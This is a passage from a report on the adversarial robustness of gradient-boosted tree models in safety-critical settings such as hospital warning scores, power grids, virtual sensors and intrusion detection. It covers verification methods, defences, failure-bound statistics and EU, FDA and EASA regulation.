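The four-tree example is small enough to work through by hand. The picture has pixel values of 101, 58 and 200, and each pixel receives noise of up to 10 in either direction, with all values equally likely. The score becomes negative only if the first pixel falls below 99.5 and the second rises above 60.5. The probabilities are 0.425 and 0.375, so both happen in about 16% of noisy copies, and the other 84% give the original answer. For this kind of noise, the safe distance is 2 × 10 × (0.84 − 0.5), or about 6.8, so changes whose sizes add up to less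 than that cannot flip the smoothed prediction. The original model's prediction flips if the first pixel is lowered by 2 and the second is raised by 3, a total change of 5.

Horváth and colleagues report up to four times as many provably correct predictions as the best earlier methods for tree models. Their program checked about 2,000 digit pictures in 1.2 seconds. It also handles tables that mix numbers and categories, and its guarantee holds even if an attacker completely changes a few categories.

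However, the guarantee in the example holds only when the sum of all changes is within the safe distance. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a road-sign picture by 3 adds up to 9,216, so a safe distance of 6.8 offers no protection against an attack like the one in the German example. A version with bell-shaped noise limits the Euclidean length of the change instead, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The method also cannot be used with deeper trees.

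### Training time and availability

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared eight ways of training tree ensembles and tuned each for both accuracy and robustness. The table shows four of them on three datasets. Each cell gives median accuracy before an attack and under attack, followed by training time.

| Method | Malware | Payment fraud | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
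| Ordinary boosted trees | 56% → 45%, 2 s | 76% → 3%, 2 s | 69% → 66%, 0.2 s |
| Chen and colleagues' boosted trees | 59% → 46%, 14 s | 74% → 41%, 3 s | 73% → 70%, 0.4 s |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees | 60% → 60%, 442 s | 78% → 78%, 2,823 s | 73% → 72%, 15 s |
| Random forest of GROOT trees | 59% → 58%, 3 s | 77% → 76%, 3 s | 70% → 69%, 0.6 s |

Training on the worst-case loss again produced the most robust boosted trees, but it took 47 minutes on no more than 10,000 rows of the fraud data. A GROOT forest trained in three seconds and was almost as robust. A team that does not need boosting could therefore start with a robust forest, although forests took longer to verify.

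Chen and colleagues' method did poorly on two of these datasets, and the researchers could not explain why. It also did much worse than the other robust methods in Guo and colleagues' tests, but it did well in Andriushchenko and Hein's. Its results seem to depend heavily on the settings and the data, so the large gain on digits is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

The near-perfect results on fraud also call for some caution. According to the study, a model can look robust by nearly always predicting the most common class, which accuracy for each class would reveal. In the same study, tuning an ordinary model for robustness was enough to compete with robust training on some datasets, so this simpler option is worth trying first.

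Robust training does not appear to be a standard option in XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, and exists mainly as research code. Chen and colleagues' version is a modified copy of XGBoost. When a software index last checked Andriushchenko and Hein's public code in 2024, it had not been updated since April 2020. A company that adopts such code would have to maintain and test it itself, which is a serious burden in a safety-critical use. Retraining on altered examples needs no special library, so it may be the easiest method to adopt, though the evidence for it is weaker.

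### Monotonic constraints

The three main libraries let users impose monotonic constraints, which force the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. An engineer could require that a higher temperature never makes a pump look healthier. This rules out glitches in that feature, because the prediction cannot change and then change back as the feature rises.

A monotonic constraint also blocks an attacker who can move a feature only in the direction that cannot lower the model's score. For example, an attacker may be able to add content to a malicious file but not remove any without breaking it. If more content can never lower the malware score, padding the file with innocent material will not help. But the constraint does not stop an attacker who can move the feature the other way. The pump model in the first section already satisfies monotonic constraints on both temperature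 and vibration, and lowering the temperature reading from 73 °C to 71.9 °C still hides the fault. The phishing attacks by Allagan and colleagues likewise made features look more legitimate, so a rule that legitimate-looking features lower the phishing score would not have stopped them.

Local robustness is very easy to check if every feature has a constraint. The lowest score within the budget occurs where each feature has moved as far as possible in its harmful direction, so a program has to evaluate the model only once. For the pump at 73 °C and 4 mm/s with a budget of 1, that point is 72 °C and 3 mm/s. The score there is still +0.375, which confirms the earlier proof. This shortcut fully applies to few real models because many features have no single harmful direction. For example, a pump may be faulty if its pressure is too high or too low.

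### Coarser inputs

Rounding the inputs removes small changes before they reach the model. It works well if most values are far from the points where the rounded result changes. If a program rounds every pixel in an image of a digit to black or white, an attacker has to move a black pixel halfway to white to have any effect.

In other cases, rounding only moves the point at which a small change flips the prediction. Suppose the pump software rounds temperatures to the nearest 5 °C. A reading of 73 °C becomes 75 °C and still indicates a fault, but a reading of 72.4 °C becomes 70 °C and indicates a healthy pump. The attacker now needs a change of only 0.6 °C, compared with 1.1 °C without rounding. Rounding also discards information the model could have used.

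Tests of rounding can be misleading, because an attack that relies on tiny trial changes fails when rounding removes those changes. Chen and colleagues note that stronger attacks defeated feature squeezing, a similar defence for neural networks. An evaluator should therefore attack or verify the model and its rounding together.

### Detecting attacks at run time

A detector flags suspicious inputs and leaves the model unchanged, so a team can add it to a model already in use without retraining. The detector by Devos and colleagues, described earlier, counts the trees in which an input's leaf differs from that of its closest training example. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* cites detection rates of up to 98% on tabular data for recent detectors, with few false alarms.

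The detector can still miss an attack if the altered input reaches a familiar combination of leaves. When the attacker lowers the pump's temperature reading to 71.9 °C, the input reaches the same leaves as the healthy pumps A, C and D in both trees, so the count is zero and the detector does not flag it. A perfect match is harder to find in a model with hundreds of trees, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for a change that flips the prediction and keeps the count low. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors for neural networks in 2017. A high detection rate against attacks that ignore the detector is little evidence that it will catch attacks designed to avoid it.

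False alarms limit a detector's usefulness even against careless attackers. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs and a plant produces 10,000 readings a day, staff must check about 100 false alarms daily. They may start to ignore alarms, or raise the detection threshold until real attacks pass too. The system also needs a safe response to each alarm, such as a second measurement or an inspection, because flagging an input does not reveal the correct prediction.

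## Where do safety and critical services depend on boosted models, and what could a flipped prediction do?

Public documents confirm that hospitals use at least one boosted model to warn staff when a patient's condition is getting worse. The evidence of deployment is weaker for power-grid security assessment, virtual sensors in vehicles and industrial plants, and intrusion detection. In all four fields, the danger of a flipped prediction depends on who can alter the input and on what people or machines do with the output.

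### A hospital warning score in daily use

eCART warns hospital staff that a patient on an ordinary ward may be about to deteriorate. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe its fifth version as a gradient boosted tree model with 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and recent trends. It predicts whether the patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The most important input is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, followed by the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving, the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours and the heart rate.

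The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software on 21 June 2024 as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)* (2024) contains the FDA's letter and the public summary of the application, which confirm the type of model. CHAI's product registry entry, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, lists the software as in production, with a release date of 1 July 2024. The Polsky Center (2024) at the University of Chicago, where the company behind eCART began, describes the software as embedded in electronic health records.

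The software converts the model's probability into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 93 is higher than about 93% of the scores of patients who do not deteriorate within a day. By default, 93 marks moderate risk and 97 high risk. When a score is flagged, staff follow the hospital's own procedure for patients at risk, such as closer monitoring. Under the approved instructions, they should not base treatment on the score alone. A flipped prediction therefore can't by itself cause a drug to be given or withheld, but it can change which patients get attention first.

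### Reading errors that need no attacker

An attacker would have trouble reaching eCART's inputs. The software ignores data from bedside monitors until a nurse or another professional confirms them, so tampering with a monitor works only if the false reading looks believable. Someone who broke into the record system could change the inputs, but could probably also alter prescriptions or test results, which would be a more direct way to hurt a patient.

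Ordinary mistakes are much more likely, and people often mismeasure the model's most important input, respiratory rate. Staff usually count breaths by eye. In *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* (Latten, Spek and colleagues, 2019), 448 nurses, doctors and medical students watched five videos of a healthy volunteer breathing at a steady rate. Only 78.2% of their answers were within 4 breaths per minute of the true rate. One cause is rounding. More than a third of the participants preferred to count for less than 30 seconds, and someone who counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four turns one missed breath into an error of 4 breaths per minute.

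Errors of this size also affect warning scores that involve no machine learning, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can add up by hand. NEWS gives 3 points, enough to trigger a warning, for a breathing rate of 25 or more, but only 2 points for a rate of 24. When the true rate was 25, 15% of the participants reported a rate too low to earn 3 points. Across all five videos, miscounts changed the NEWS points in 18.2% of cases and the points on an older score, MEWS, in 37.1%. A hospital that replaced eCART with a hand-calculated score would therefore still have thresholds that a small error can cross.

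eCART discards physiologically impossible values and uses the most recent earlier reading instead. If a nurse types 250 instead of 25, the software should reject the entry, but it may then fall back on a normal rate from several hours before. A plausible error, such as 20 instead of 25, passes the check.

Churpek and colleagues compared the scores eCART produced live during 162,335 hospital stays with scores they calculated later from the stored records. The live scores were slightly worse at separating patients who deteriorated from those who did not. When one score was picked at random from each group, the deteriorating patient's score was higher 81.7% of the time for live scores and 82.5% for recalculated ones. The researchers suggest that staff had corrected some values or entered others late. The average loss from such ordinary data problems appears small, but the comparison does not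 show how many individual patients crossed a threshold because of a wrong value. The performance data in the FDA summary cover accuracy, patient subgroups and use by staff, and include no test with deliberately altered readings.

### From a miscounted breath to a late transfer

The following case uses invented scores and assumes that many of the model's trees split on a breathing rate of 22 breaths per minute. A nurse counts the patient's breaths for 15 seconds every four hours.

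| Time | True rate | Recorded rate | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 18 | 16 | 85 | No flag |
| 02:00 | 25 | 20 | 91 | No flag (a count of 24 would have given 94) |
| 06:00 | 27 | 28 | 96 | Flag, and the nurse calls a doctor |
| 07:00 | – | – | – | The patient needs intensive care |

At 02:00 the nurse counts five breaths instead of six, so the highest recorded rate of the past day stays below 22, the score stays below 93, and the ward has one hour of warning instead of five. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of six scores in 362,926 hospital stays, cites earlier research suggesting that moving a patient to intensive care within four to six hours of the first signs may improve outcomes. The four hours lost to the miscount could be most of that time.

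Several things can interrupt this sequence. The nurse may notice that the patient looks ill, or a blood test may raise the score before 06:00. During live testing the software calculated a median of 74 scores per stay, roughly one an hour, so a new result can correct the prediction quickly. But a wrong breathing rate stays in the calculation until someone counts again, and Latten and colleagues note that staff record breathing rate less often than any other vital sign.

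A four-hour delay matters more for some patients than for others. In the earlier test on stored records, a score of 93 came a median of 16 hours before deterioration, which leaves time to act even after such a delay. In a quarter of cases, however, the warning came an hour or less before deterioration.

Recording too high a rate has a longer-lasting effect. If a patient breathes 19 times a minute and the nurse records 24, that reading can remain the 24-hour maximum for a full day unless someone corrects it. Such errors were also more common in the video experiment. At a true rate of 19, 13.8% of participants reported 22 or more, while at a true rate of 25, only 5.8% reported less than 22. With a threshold at 22, miscounting would therefore probably cause more false alarms than missed alarms.

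### What missed and false alarms cost

A missed alarm can lead to a patient's death, but false alarms, which each take up a few minutes of a nurse's time, are far more common. The table uses the results of the live test in 21 hospitals, as Innolitics reproduces them. It counts scores rather than patients, and one patient can have many flagged scores in a row.

| Threshold | Correct flags | False flags | Scores before deterioration with no flag |
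|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 139,043 | 1,424,605 | 145,635 |
| 97 | 96,051 | 579,228 | 188,627 |

At a threshold of 93, there were about ten false flags for every correct one. Lowering the threshold from 97 to 93 added 42,992 correct flags and 845,377 false ones, or about 20 false flags for each extra correct one. A hospital that chooses 93 in effect judges that one more correct flag is worth about 20 false ones. That judgement can be wrong if staff become so used to false alarms that they respond slowly to all flags.

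The model also failed to flag slightly more than half of the scores taken in the day before a deterioration. Many patients show few signs a day ahead, so most of these misses probably have nothing to do with small input errors, and making the model perfectly robust would not prevent them.

### When the score should have moved and didn't

A medical model can also respond too little to dangerous changes in a patient's condition. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested research models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They took records of surviving patients with healthy readings, replaced one or more vital signs with dangerous values and checked whether the predicted risk rose. Their XGBoost model used 714 numbers calculated from 17 measurements over 48 hours,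 and its predictions changed little. A random forest responded to most of the altered vital signs, but not to very fast breathing.

These tests are demanding, and some may be unrealistic. The single-sign tests left every other reading healthy, but a real patient who breathes dangerously fast for two days would usually have other abnormal readings too. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 altered records, and the researchers labelled the rest from published ranges. A dangerous vital sign does not always lead to death, so some of the low predictions may have been correct. Still, a model whose predictions barely change in response to extreme readings is a poor choice for a warning system.

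The result complicates the case for robust training in medicine. Pias and colleagues warn that making a model smoother could make it even less sensitive to real changes in a patient. Brandt and colleagues found that boosted models were comparatively robust when one sensor failed, but a model whose output barely changes when a thermometer breaks may also miss a real fever. A hospital would need to test both small input changes that should not affect the prediction and large ones that should. The implausible breast-cancer estimates described earlier show that a model can be too sensitive in one region of its inputs even if it is not sensitive enough in another.

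### Power-grid security assessment

Grid operators need to know whether the network would survive a sudden fault, such as the loss of a line. Full simulations are accurate but slow, so researchers train models to answer quickly. *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge, 2024) describes the typical inputs as voltages, phase angles, power flows, generation and load across the network. The model labels the network "secure" or "insecure" for a given fault, and operators could use that label to decide whether to change generation or reduce load before a fault occurs.

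Za'ter and colleagues built a research prototype, which they trained and tested on simulations of a standard network with 68 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. They list tree ensembles among the methods researchers have tried, but they propose a neural network. They conclude that machine learning models have not yet fully met the requirements of this task. Their paper is evidence of what a boosted model might do in a control room, but it does not show that any control room already uses one.

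Some flips in this field would be correct. One criterion for the "insecure" label is based on δ, the largest angle between the rotors of any two generators after the fault. The researchers calculate an index, 100 × (360 − δ)/(360 + δ), and call the state insecure if it falls below 10. An angle of 294 degrees gives 10.1, which is secure by this criterion, and 295 degrees gives 9.9, which is insecure. A correct model has to change its prediction between these two states, as with the admissions cut-off described earlier.

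Faulty meters, delayed data or an intruder in the communication network could change the inputs. Physics limits which changes are believable. Suppose two lines bring 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation that supplies 100. If an attacker lowers the first reading to 55, a simple check can detect that the numbers no longer balance. The attacker can restore the balance by lowering the reported load to 95, but that requires control of a second meter, and the changes must also agree with voltages and flows elsewhere.

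A per-feature budget ignores these links, so it includes many impossible combinations. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes a test framework that respects the physical constraints. For some operating points, no change permitted by the framework could flip the prediction, so the researchers measured the share of such points as well as the size of successful changes. An attack that ignores the constraints can make a grid model look more fragile than it is. A proof that the model is robust to all changes within a budget still holds for the realistic ones.

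A missed alarm can cost less on average than a false one. In an invented example, making the grid safe for an hour costs €20,000, a blackout costs €100 million, and the fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in that hour. The expected cost of a missed alarm is then €10,000, half the cost of a false one. But if an attacker can both hide the insecure state and trip the line, the fault is almost certain and the expected cost approaches €100 million. A calculation based on random faults could therefore seriously underestimate the cost of a coordinated attack.

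The obvious safeguard is to check the model's answer with a full simulation. Operators who simulate only the states that the model labels insecure will catch its false alarms but not the insecure states it labels secure. To catch those, they would also have to simulate some of the states labeled secure, particularly those close to the boundary or unlike the training data. Za'ter and colleagues include a distance-based confidence measure that could help select these states. Their framework also compares the network's current layout with the one used in training and retrains the model if the two differ too much.

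### Virtual sensors in vehicles and plants

Virtual sensors estimate one quantity from readings of others, as an alternative to physical instruments. Brandt and colleagues describe them as often safety-critical. In their benchmark, virtual sensors estimate a battery's charge from current, voltage and temperature, and a chemical concentration in a simulated plant from 33 other measurements. One of the researchers works at Toyota Racing, which suggests industrial interest, but the benchmark does not document a boosted virtual sensor in a production vehicle or a working plant.

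Hardware is the most likely source of error. Heat, electrical noise, blocked sensors and poor calibration can distort readings, and the distorted values often stay within the normal range. In the benchmark's linear drift fault, the first reading in each window is correct and the error grows steadily. At 10% severity, the last reading is off by only 0.3 standard deviations, so an alarm that responds only to impossible values would not go off.

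Suppose this kind of drift makes a car's software estimate a battery charge of 30% when the true value is 15%. The driver passes a charging station, and the car later stops on a busy road. If the software instead underestimates the charge, the driver makes an unnecessary stop. In a chemical plant, underestimating a concentration could let a dangerous reaction continue, and overestimating it could shut the plant down. These models estimate quantities rather than choose between classes, so the relevant limit is the largest error that the rest of the system can tolerate.

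The benchmark tests each window of recorded data separately, so it does not show how an error affects later readings. If a controller acts on a wrong estimate, it changes the temperature, speed or flow that the sensors measure next. A small error could then correct itself or get worse with each step, and engineers would need to test the model and controller together to find out which. They could also check the estimate against a simple physical calculation or a second sensor, as long as that check does not depend on the same faulty reading.

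An attacker would need to access the wiring or the control network, or physically affect the sensor, for example by heating it. An attacker with network access might find it simpler to send a false command directly, but operators may mistake a slightly altered reading for ordinary drift.

### Intrusion detection for essential services

Intrusion detection differs from the other three fields because the attacker produces much of the input. A detector uses features of network connections, such as their duration and the number of bytes sent, to separate normal traffic from attacks, and it may alert an analyst or block the connection automatically. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks and the finance software company Quicken, describes random forests and XGBoost as widely deployed in production security systems. This makes it plausible that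 hospitals or power companies use boosted detectors, but the paper does not name a product or an essential service that depends on such models.

As reported earlier, small changes cut the average accuracy of that study's XGBoost traffic detector to about 30%, though some of the altered records may describe impossible traffic. Real intruders can delay packets or add padding fairly easily, but they have less freedom to shorten a message that must carry a certain command or to break protocol rules. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* therefore has experts set separate limits on how far each feature can rise or fall, much as GROOT does.

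An intruder the model misses still has to reach the equipment and issue harmful commands to cut off power or water, and other defences may stop them first. A false alarm that only alerts an analyst takes up some of the analyst's time, but one that automatically blocks traffic could stop a legitimate command from reaching a pump or a circuit breaker. An attacker might try to cause false alarms for that purpose. A safer design might let a person approve any block that affects control traffic.

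Human review is less reliable if the attack also distorts the explanation analysts see. Many security tools show how much each feature contributed to an alert. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the ZOO attack rarely changed the XGBoost models' predictions but did change these explanations. The researchers measured the explanations' stability on a scale where 1 means no drift, 0.5 means drift that grows steadily with the attack budget, and values near 0 mean that almost all the drift occurs at the smallest budgets. XGBoost scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and random forests between 0.14 and 0.29. These scores measure how early the drift occurs, not how large it is, so they don't show how many analysts would be misled.

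Some common robustness measures also work poorly for boosted models. *Benchmark Evaluation of Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), a study of smart grids, estimates a detector's sensitivity from the largest ratio of output change to input change between pairs of examples. A boosted model's score jumps at thresholds, so this ratio has no upper limit. If the sample has no pair close to a threshold with one example on each side, the estimate can be low and make the model look much steadier than it is.

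### How realistic is the threat?

One side of this dispute regards worst-case perturbations as a remote danger. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* summarises the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, who criticise much of the security research for borrowing its assumptions from computer vision. Network traffic has to follow protocols, so an attacker cannot change it as freely as the pixels of a stored image. Pias and colleagues likewise state that testing with deliberate manipulation does not apply to their medical setting. Hospital records and plant networks also have access controls, and an intruder who gets past them can often cause harm without fooling a model. On this view, money for robustness proofs would be better spent on improved sensors, staff training or network security.

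The other side points out that a prediction can flip without an attacker. The smart-grid benchmark describes adversarial robustness as the worst case of unforeseen randomness, and the breathing-rate experiment shows that large reading errors are common. Rare failures also add up when a model makes many decisions. eCART produced about 21.5 million scores in its live test. If small reading errors pushed one score in 10,000 across a threshold, a rate invented for illustration, about 2,150 scores would change sides. Most of those would do no harm, but a hospital cannot dismiss a failure just because it is unlikely for any one patient.

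This second argument has a weak point, because a worst-case test does not measure how often failures happen. Even if an attack flips 30% of predictions within a budget, random errors of the same size may flip very few, as the pump example showed. To estimate the risk from miscounted breaths, researchers would have to apply realistic counting errors to real records and see how many alerts change. But if they can prove that no change of up to 4 breaths per minute flips a patient's prediction, they don't need to know how often nurses make such errors.

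The first position is stronger for deliberate attacks on hospital scores, because the inputs are hard to reach and few people have a motive. It is weakest for intrusion detection, where attackers choose their traffic and can try again after each failure. For grids and plants, its strength depends on how many readings an intruder could alter consistently, which varies by site.

The perturbation results for all four fields come from experiments with recorded, simulated or staged data, so they do not show that a small input change has fooled a boosted model in service and led to an accident. Such an event could be difficult to recognise. eCART did not flag about half of the scores in the day before a deterioration, so a miss caused by one wrong breathing rate would look like any other miss. Investigators could identify it only if the hospital had kept the exact inputs and model version, and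 someone reran the calculation with the correct reading.

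## What evidence of robustness should a safety-critical use require?

A result such as "88% of inputs proved robust for a budget of 3" applies to one model and one list of inputs. To use it in a safety argument, a manufacturer has to show that the budget covers the errors and attacks the system will face, and that the tested inputs resemble those the system will receive. The manufacturer also has to work out what happens after a prediction flips. The EU's AI Act, US guidance on medical devices, European guidance on aviation and the ISO/IEC series on robustness leave most of this work to the manufacturer. None of them appears to require a proof of local robustness or set a minimum share of inputs that must be verified.

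### A budget for each feature

For sensor faults, engineers can derive the budget from the equipment. Suppose the pump's temperature sensor is accurate to 0.5 °C, can drift by 0.4 °C between calibrations, and rounds to the nearest 0.1 °C, adding up to 0.05 °C of error. The reading can then be wrong by up to 0.95 °C. A similar sum for vibration might give 0.5 mm/s. With these budgets, the model is locally robust for the pump at 73 °C and 4 mm/s, because the temperature stays above the 72 °C threshold. It is not robust for a pump at 72.9 °C and 4 mm/s.

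Adding the three errors assumes that all of them reach their maximum together. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.64 °C here. That is a reasonable estimate of a typical large error, but the actual error can exceed it, and the pump at 72.9 °C would pass with this smaller budget. The budget also depends on maintenance. If the plant skips a calibration and the drift reaches 0.8 °C, a proof for 0.95 °C no longer covers every reading.

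Some errors have no firm limit. In the breathing-rate experiment described earlier, a proof of robustness to errors of up to 4 breaths per minute would leave about one in five measurements uncovered, and a hospital would need other evidence for those.

An attacker who can write to the temperature channel can send any value the software accepts, even one outside the sensor's tolerance, so the budget for that feature should be the whole accepted range. Under that budget, the prediction for the pump at 73 °C is not robust, because a false reading of 60 °C hides the fault. Retraining cannot solve this if the other readings look normal, so the plant would have to protect the channel or add a second sensor. Features that the attacker cannot alter keep budgets based on sensor tolerance.

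Researchers seldom base perturbation budgets on measurement error. In their house-price test, Einziger and colleagues allowed all six area features to change by 160 square feet and did not link that figure to measurement error. A change of that size is 0.4% of a 40,000-square-foot plot but 18% of a 900-square-foot home.

### Which inputs and results count

A per-feature budget allows some combinations of values that are impossible in practice. An evaluator can exclude these by adding conditions to the verification, for example that the power flowing into a substation must match the power flowing out, within the meters' error. This removes irrelevant counter-examples, but a mistaken exclusion leaves a gap in the proof. If a pump has two temperature probes that normally agree to within 2 °C, and the evaluator excludes all larger differences, the proof does not cover a broken probe.

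An exclusion is safe if the software rejects the excluded readings before they reach the model. The software's response to a rejected reading also needs checking, because replacing the reading with an earlier value, as eCART does, can hide a change in the patient's condition.

The evaluator also has to decide which results count as successes. The table shows invented results for 1,000 pump readings.

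| Verification result | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 930 | 12 |
| Counter-example found | 35 | 8 |
| No answer in time | 13 | 2 |

Only the 930 readings in the first cell support a claim of safety, so the figure to report is 93%. The verified share is higher, at 94.2%, because it also includes 12 predictions that are wrong and stay wrong under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving out the timeouts would raise it to 95.6%, but that would be misleading because the inputs on which a solver runs out of time may be unusually fragile. A timeout should count as unproved until a longer computation settles it.

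The correct answer must also be the same for every input within the perturbation budget. If pumps of this type are faulty from 75 °C upwards, a proof that the model predicts "healthy" from 74 to 76 °C shows that the model is wrong for half of that range.

Faulty and healthy pumps also need separate totals, so that a good score on the common class does not hide missed faults.

### Why local proofs do not cover new inputs

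A local proof covers only a small box around one known input, and a new reading will usually fall outside every box an evaluator has checked. Einziger and colleagues acknowledge that local definitions "do not guarantee much regarding the model itself", so they also report the share of inputs they verified as robust.

Covering the whole input space with proofs is feasible only for very small problems. If temperature can range over 120 °C and vibration over 20 mm/s, and each proof covers a box measuring 2 °C by 2 mm/s, 600 boxes fill the space. Ten features that are each divided into 60 intervals would require about 6 × 10^17 boxes. Some of the proofs near the decision boundary would also inevitably fail.

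Alternatively, a system can try to prove robustness for each new input as it arrives, as the large-spread models described earlier allow. Such a proof does not show that the prediction is correct.

The other alternative is to verify a sample and estimate how often new inputs would fail.

### From a sample to a failure bound

Suppose an evaluator draws 860 independent inputs from the population the system will meet, and the model is correct and provably robust on all of them. This does not show that the failure share is zero. If the true share is p, the probability that all 860 inputs pass is (1 − p)^860. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

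p = 1 − 0.05^(1/860) ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35%

Dividing 3 by the number of inputs gives almost the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true share were above 0.35%, a sample of this size would have no failures less than 5% of the time.

One failure among the 860 inputs raises the bound to about 0.55%, and five raise it to about 1.2%. To lower it, the evaluator needs to test many more inputs.

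| Upper bound wanted | Inputs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Three million proofs would take about 22 hours at 26 milliseconds each, the slowest average for the large-spread models, and about 177 days at 5.1 seconds each, the clique method's average on handwritten digits. Collecting 3 million independent and correctly labelled inputs may be harder than verifying them.

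The independence of the inputs matters as much as their number. If the 860 pictures are video frames of only 20 signs, and frames of the same sign nearly always pass or fail together, the sample gives little more information than 20 independent inputs would. The upper bound is then almost 14%.

The traffic-sign sample would not qualify. The solver found counter-examples for at least 10% of the pictures, so the calculation for zero failures does not apply. The highest verified share was 88%, which left 12% unproved. That would give an upper bound of about 14% if the sample were otherwise suitable, but all the pictures came from the training set, and the test did not require the label to be correct.

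The researchers also drew 20 pictures from each class, however common the sign is. Suppose one sign makes up 90% of those on the road and fails 5% of the time, while another makes up the remaining 10% and fails 35% of the time. A test with equal numbers of pictures of each would give a failure rate of 20%, but the rate on the road would be 8%. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting the classes by their true frequencies, if those are known.

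Choosing the best of several models after seeing the results introduces another bias, because the best result may be partly due to luck. The evaluator should fix the model, the budget and the pass mark in advance, or test the chosen model on a fresh sample.

### Why the failure share is not an accident rate

A non-robust input leads to an accident only if it changes in a way that flips the prediction, nothing corrects the prediction in time, and the resulting action hurts someone. The following invented figures describe a pump monitor that takes 1,000 readings a day.

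| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per year | 1,000 a day | 365,000 |
| Non-robust readings | 0.35% | about 1,280 a year |
| Flips from sensor error | 1 in 1,000 non-robust readings | about 1.3 a year |
| Injuries | 1 in 500 flips | one in about 390 years |

The third row changes completely if there is an attacker. Someone who can make any change within the budget has about 1,280 opportunities a year, or three to four a day, and can wait for the moment when a false reading would do the most harm. The same failure share can therefore mean a negligible risk from random errors but a serious risk from sabotage.

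The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent. A badly calibrated sensor can shift every reading for weeks, so a backup meant to correct one false prediction may have to correct hundreds. The table leaves out accidents unrelated to perturbations, such as those that follow an ordinary wrong prediction.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, AI systems classified as high-risk must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and manufacturers may use backups and fail-safe plans for this. The cybersecurity rules mention adversarial examples by name and require technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to them.

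Article 15 requires neither a numerical threshold nor a formal proof. A manufacturer could offer a proof, test results or a backup system as evidence. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make "appropriate" more precise.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act. These include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, so a power-grid model could be affected. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

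The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A virtual sensor that triggers an emergency shutdown would therefore probably count as a safety component, but one that saves energy could be excluded.

For some products, Article 15 will not apply directly even in 2028. Lawmakers write the AI requirements for cars and aircraft into each sector's own legislation, and the Omnibus extended this approach to machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. A car that misreads an 80 sign therefore falls mainly under vehicle approval rules, such as the speed-assistance test described earlier.

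### Medical devices, aviation and the ISO/IEC series

In the United States, the main document on evidence for AI in medical devices is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It is non-binding and was still marked as a draft in July 2026. In October, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

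The draft deals mostly with sample quality. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data, kept away from the developers and generally collected at different sites. It suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be enough for clinical validation. Manufacturers should set performance criteria in advance and report confidence intervals. The traffic-sign sample would fail the first of these recommendations.

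The FDA also expects manufacturers to assess risks under normal and fault conditions, including user error. For a hospital warning score, that could mean adding realistic counting errors to recorded breathing rates. The draft does not set a numerical threshold for robustness or require formal proof.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific technical guidance in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The agency says applicants should verify that a model stays stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, across its operating conditions. They should also test it in adverse conditions, on inputs unlike the training data and on adversarial cases. Neither objective includes a numerical threshold.

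The paper calls formal methods a promising way to show robustness but says they are limited to local evaluations. This is slightly too pessimistic for boosted models, because the sensitivity tools described earlier can prove some properties for all inputs. EASA also suggests using optimisation, including mixed integer programming, to find adversarial inputs and add them to the training data.

EASA expects specific methods, such as formal methods, to be necessary for checking that a model keeps its properties when engineers convert it for the onboard computer. Suppose the converted model stores thresholds as whole numbers, so a threshold of 71.6 °C becomes 72 °C. A reading of 71.8 °C then takes the left branch instead of the right, and a proof for the original model may no longer hold for the converted one.

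EASA is still preparing binding requirements for aviation and published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation.

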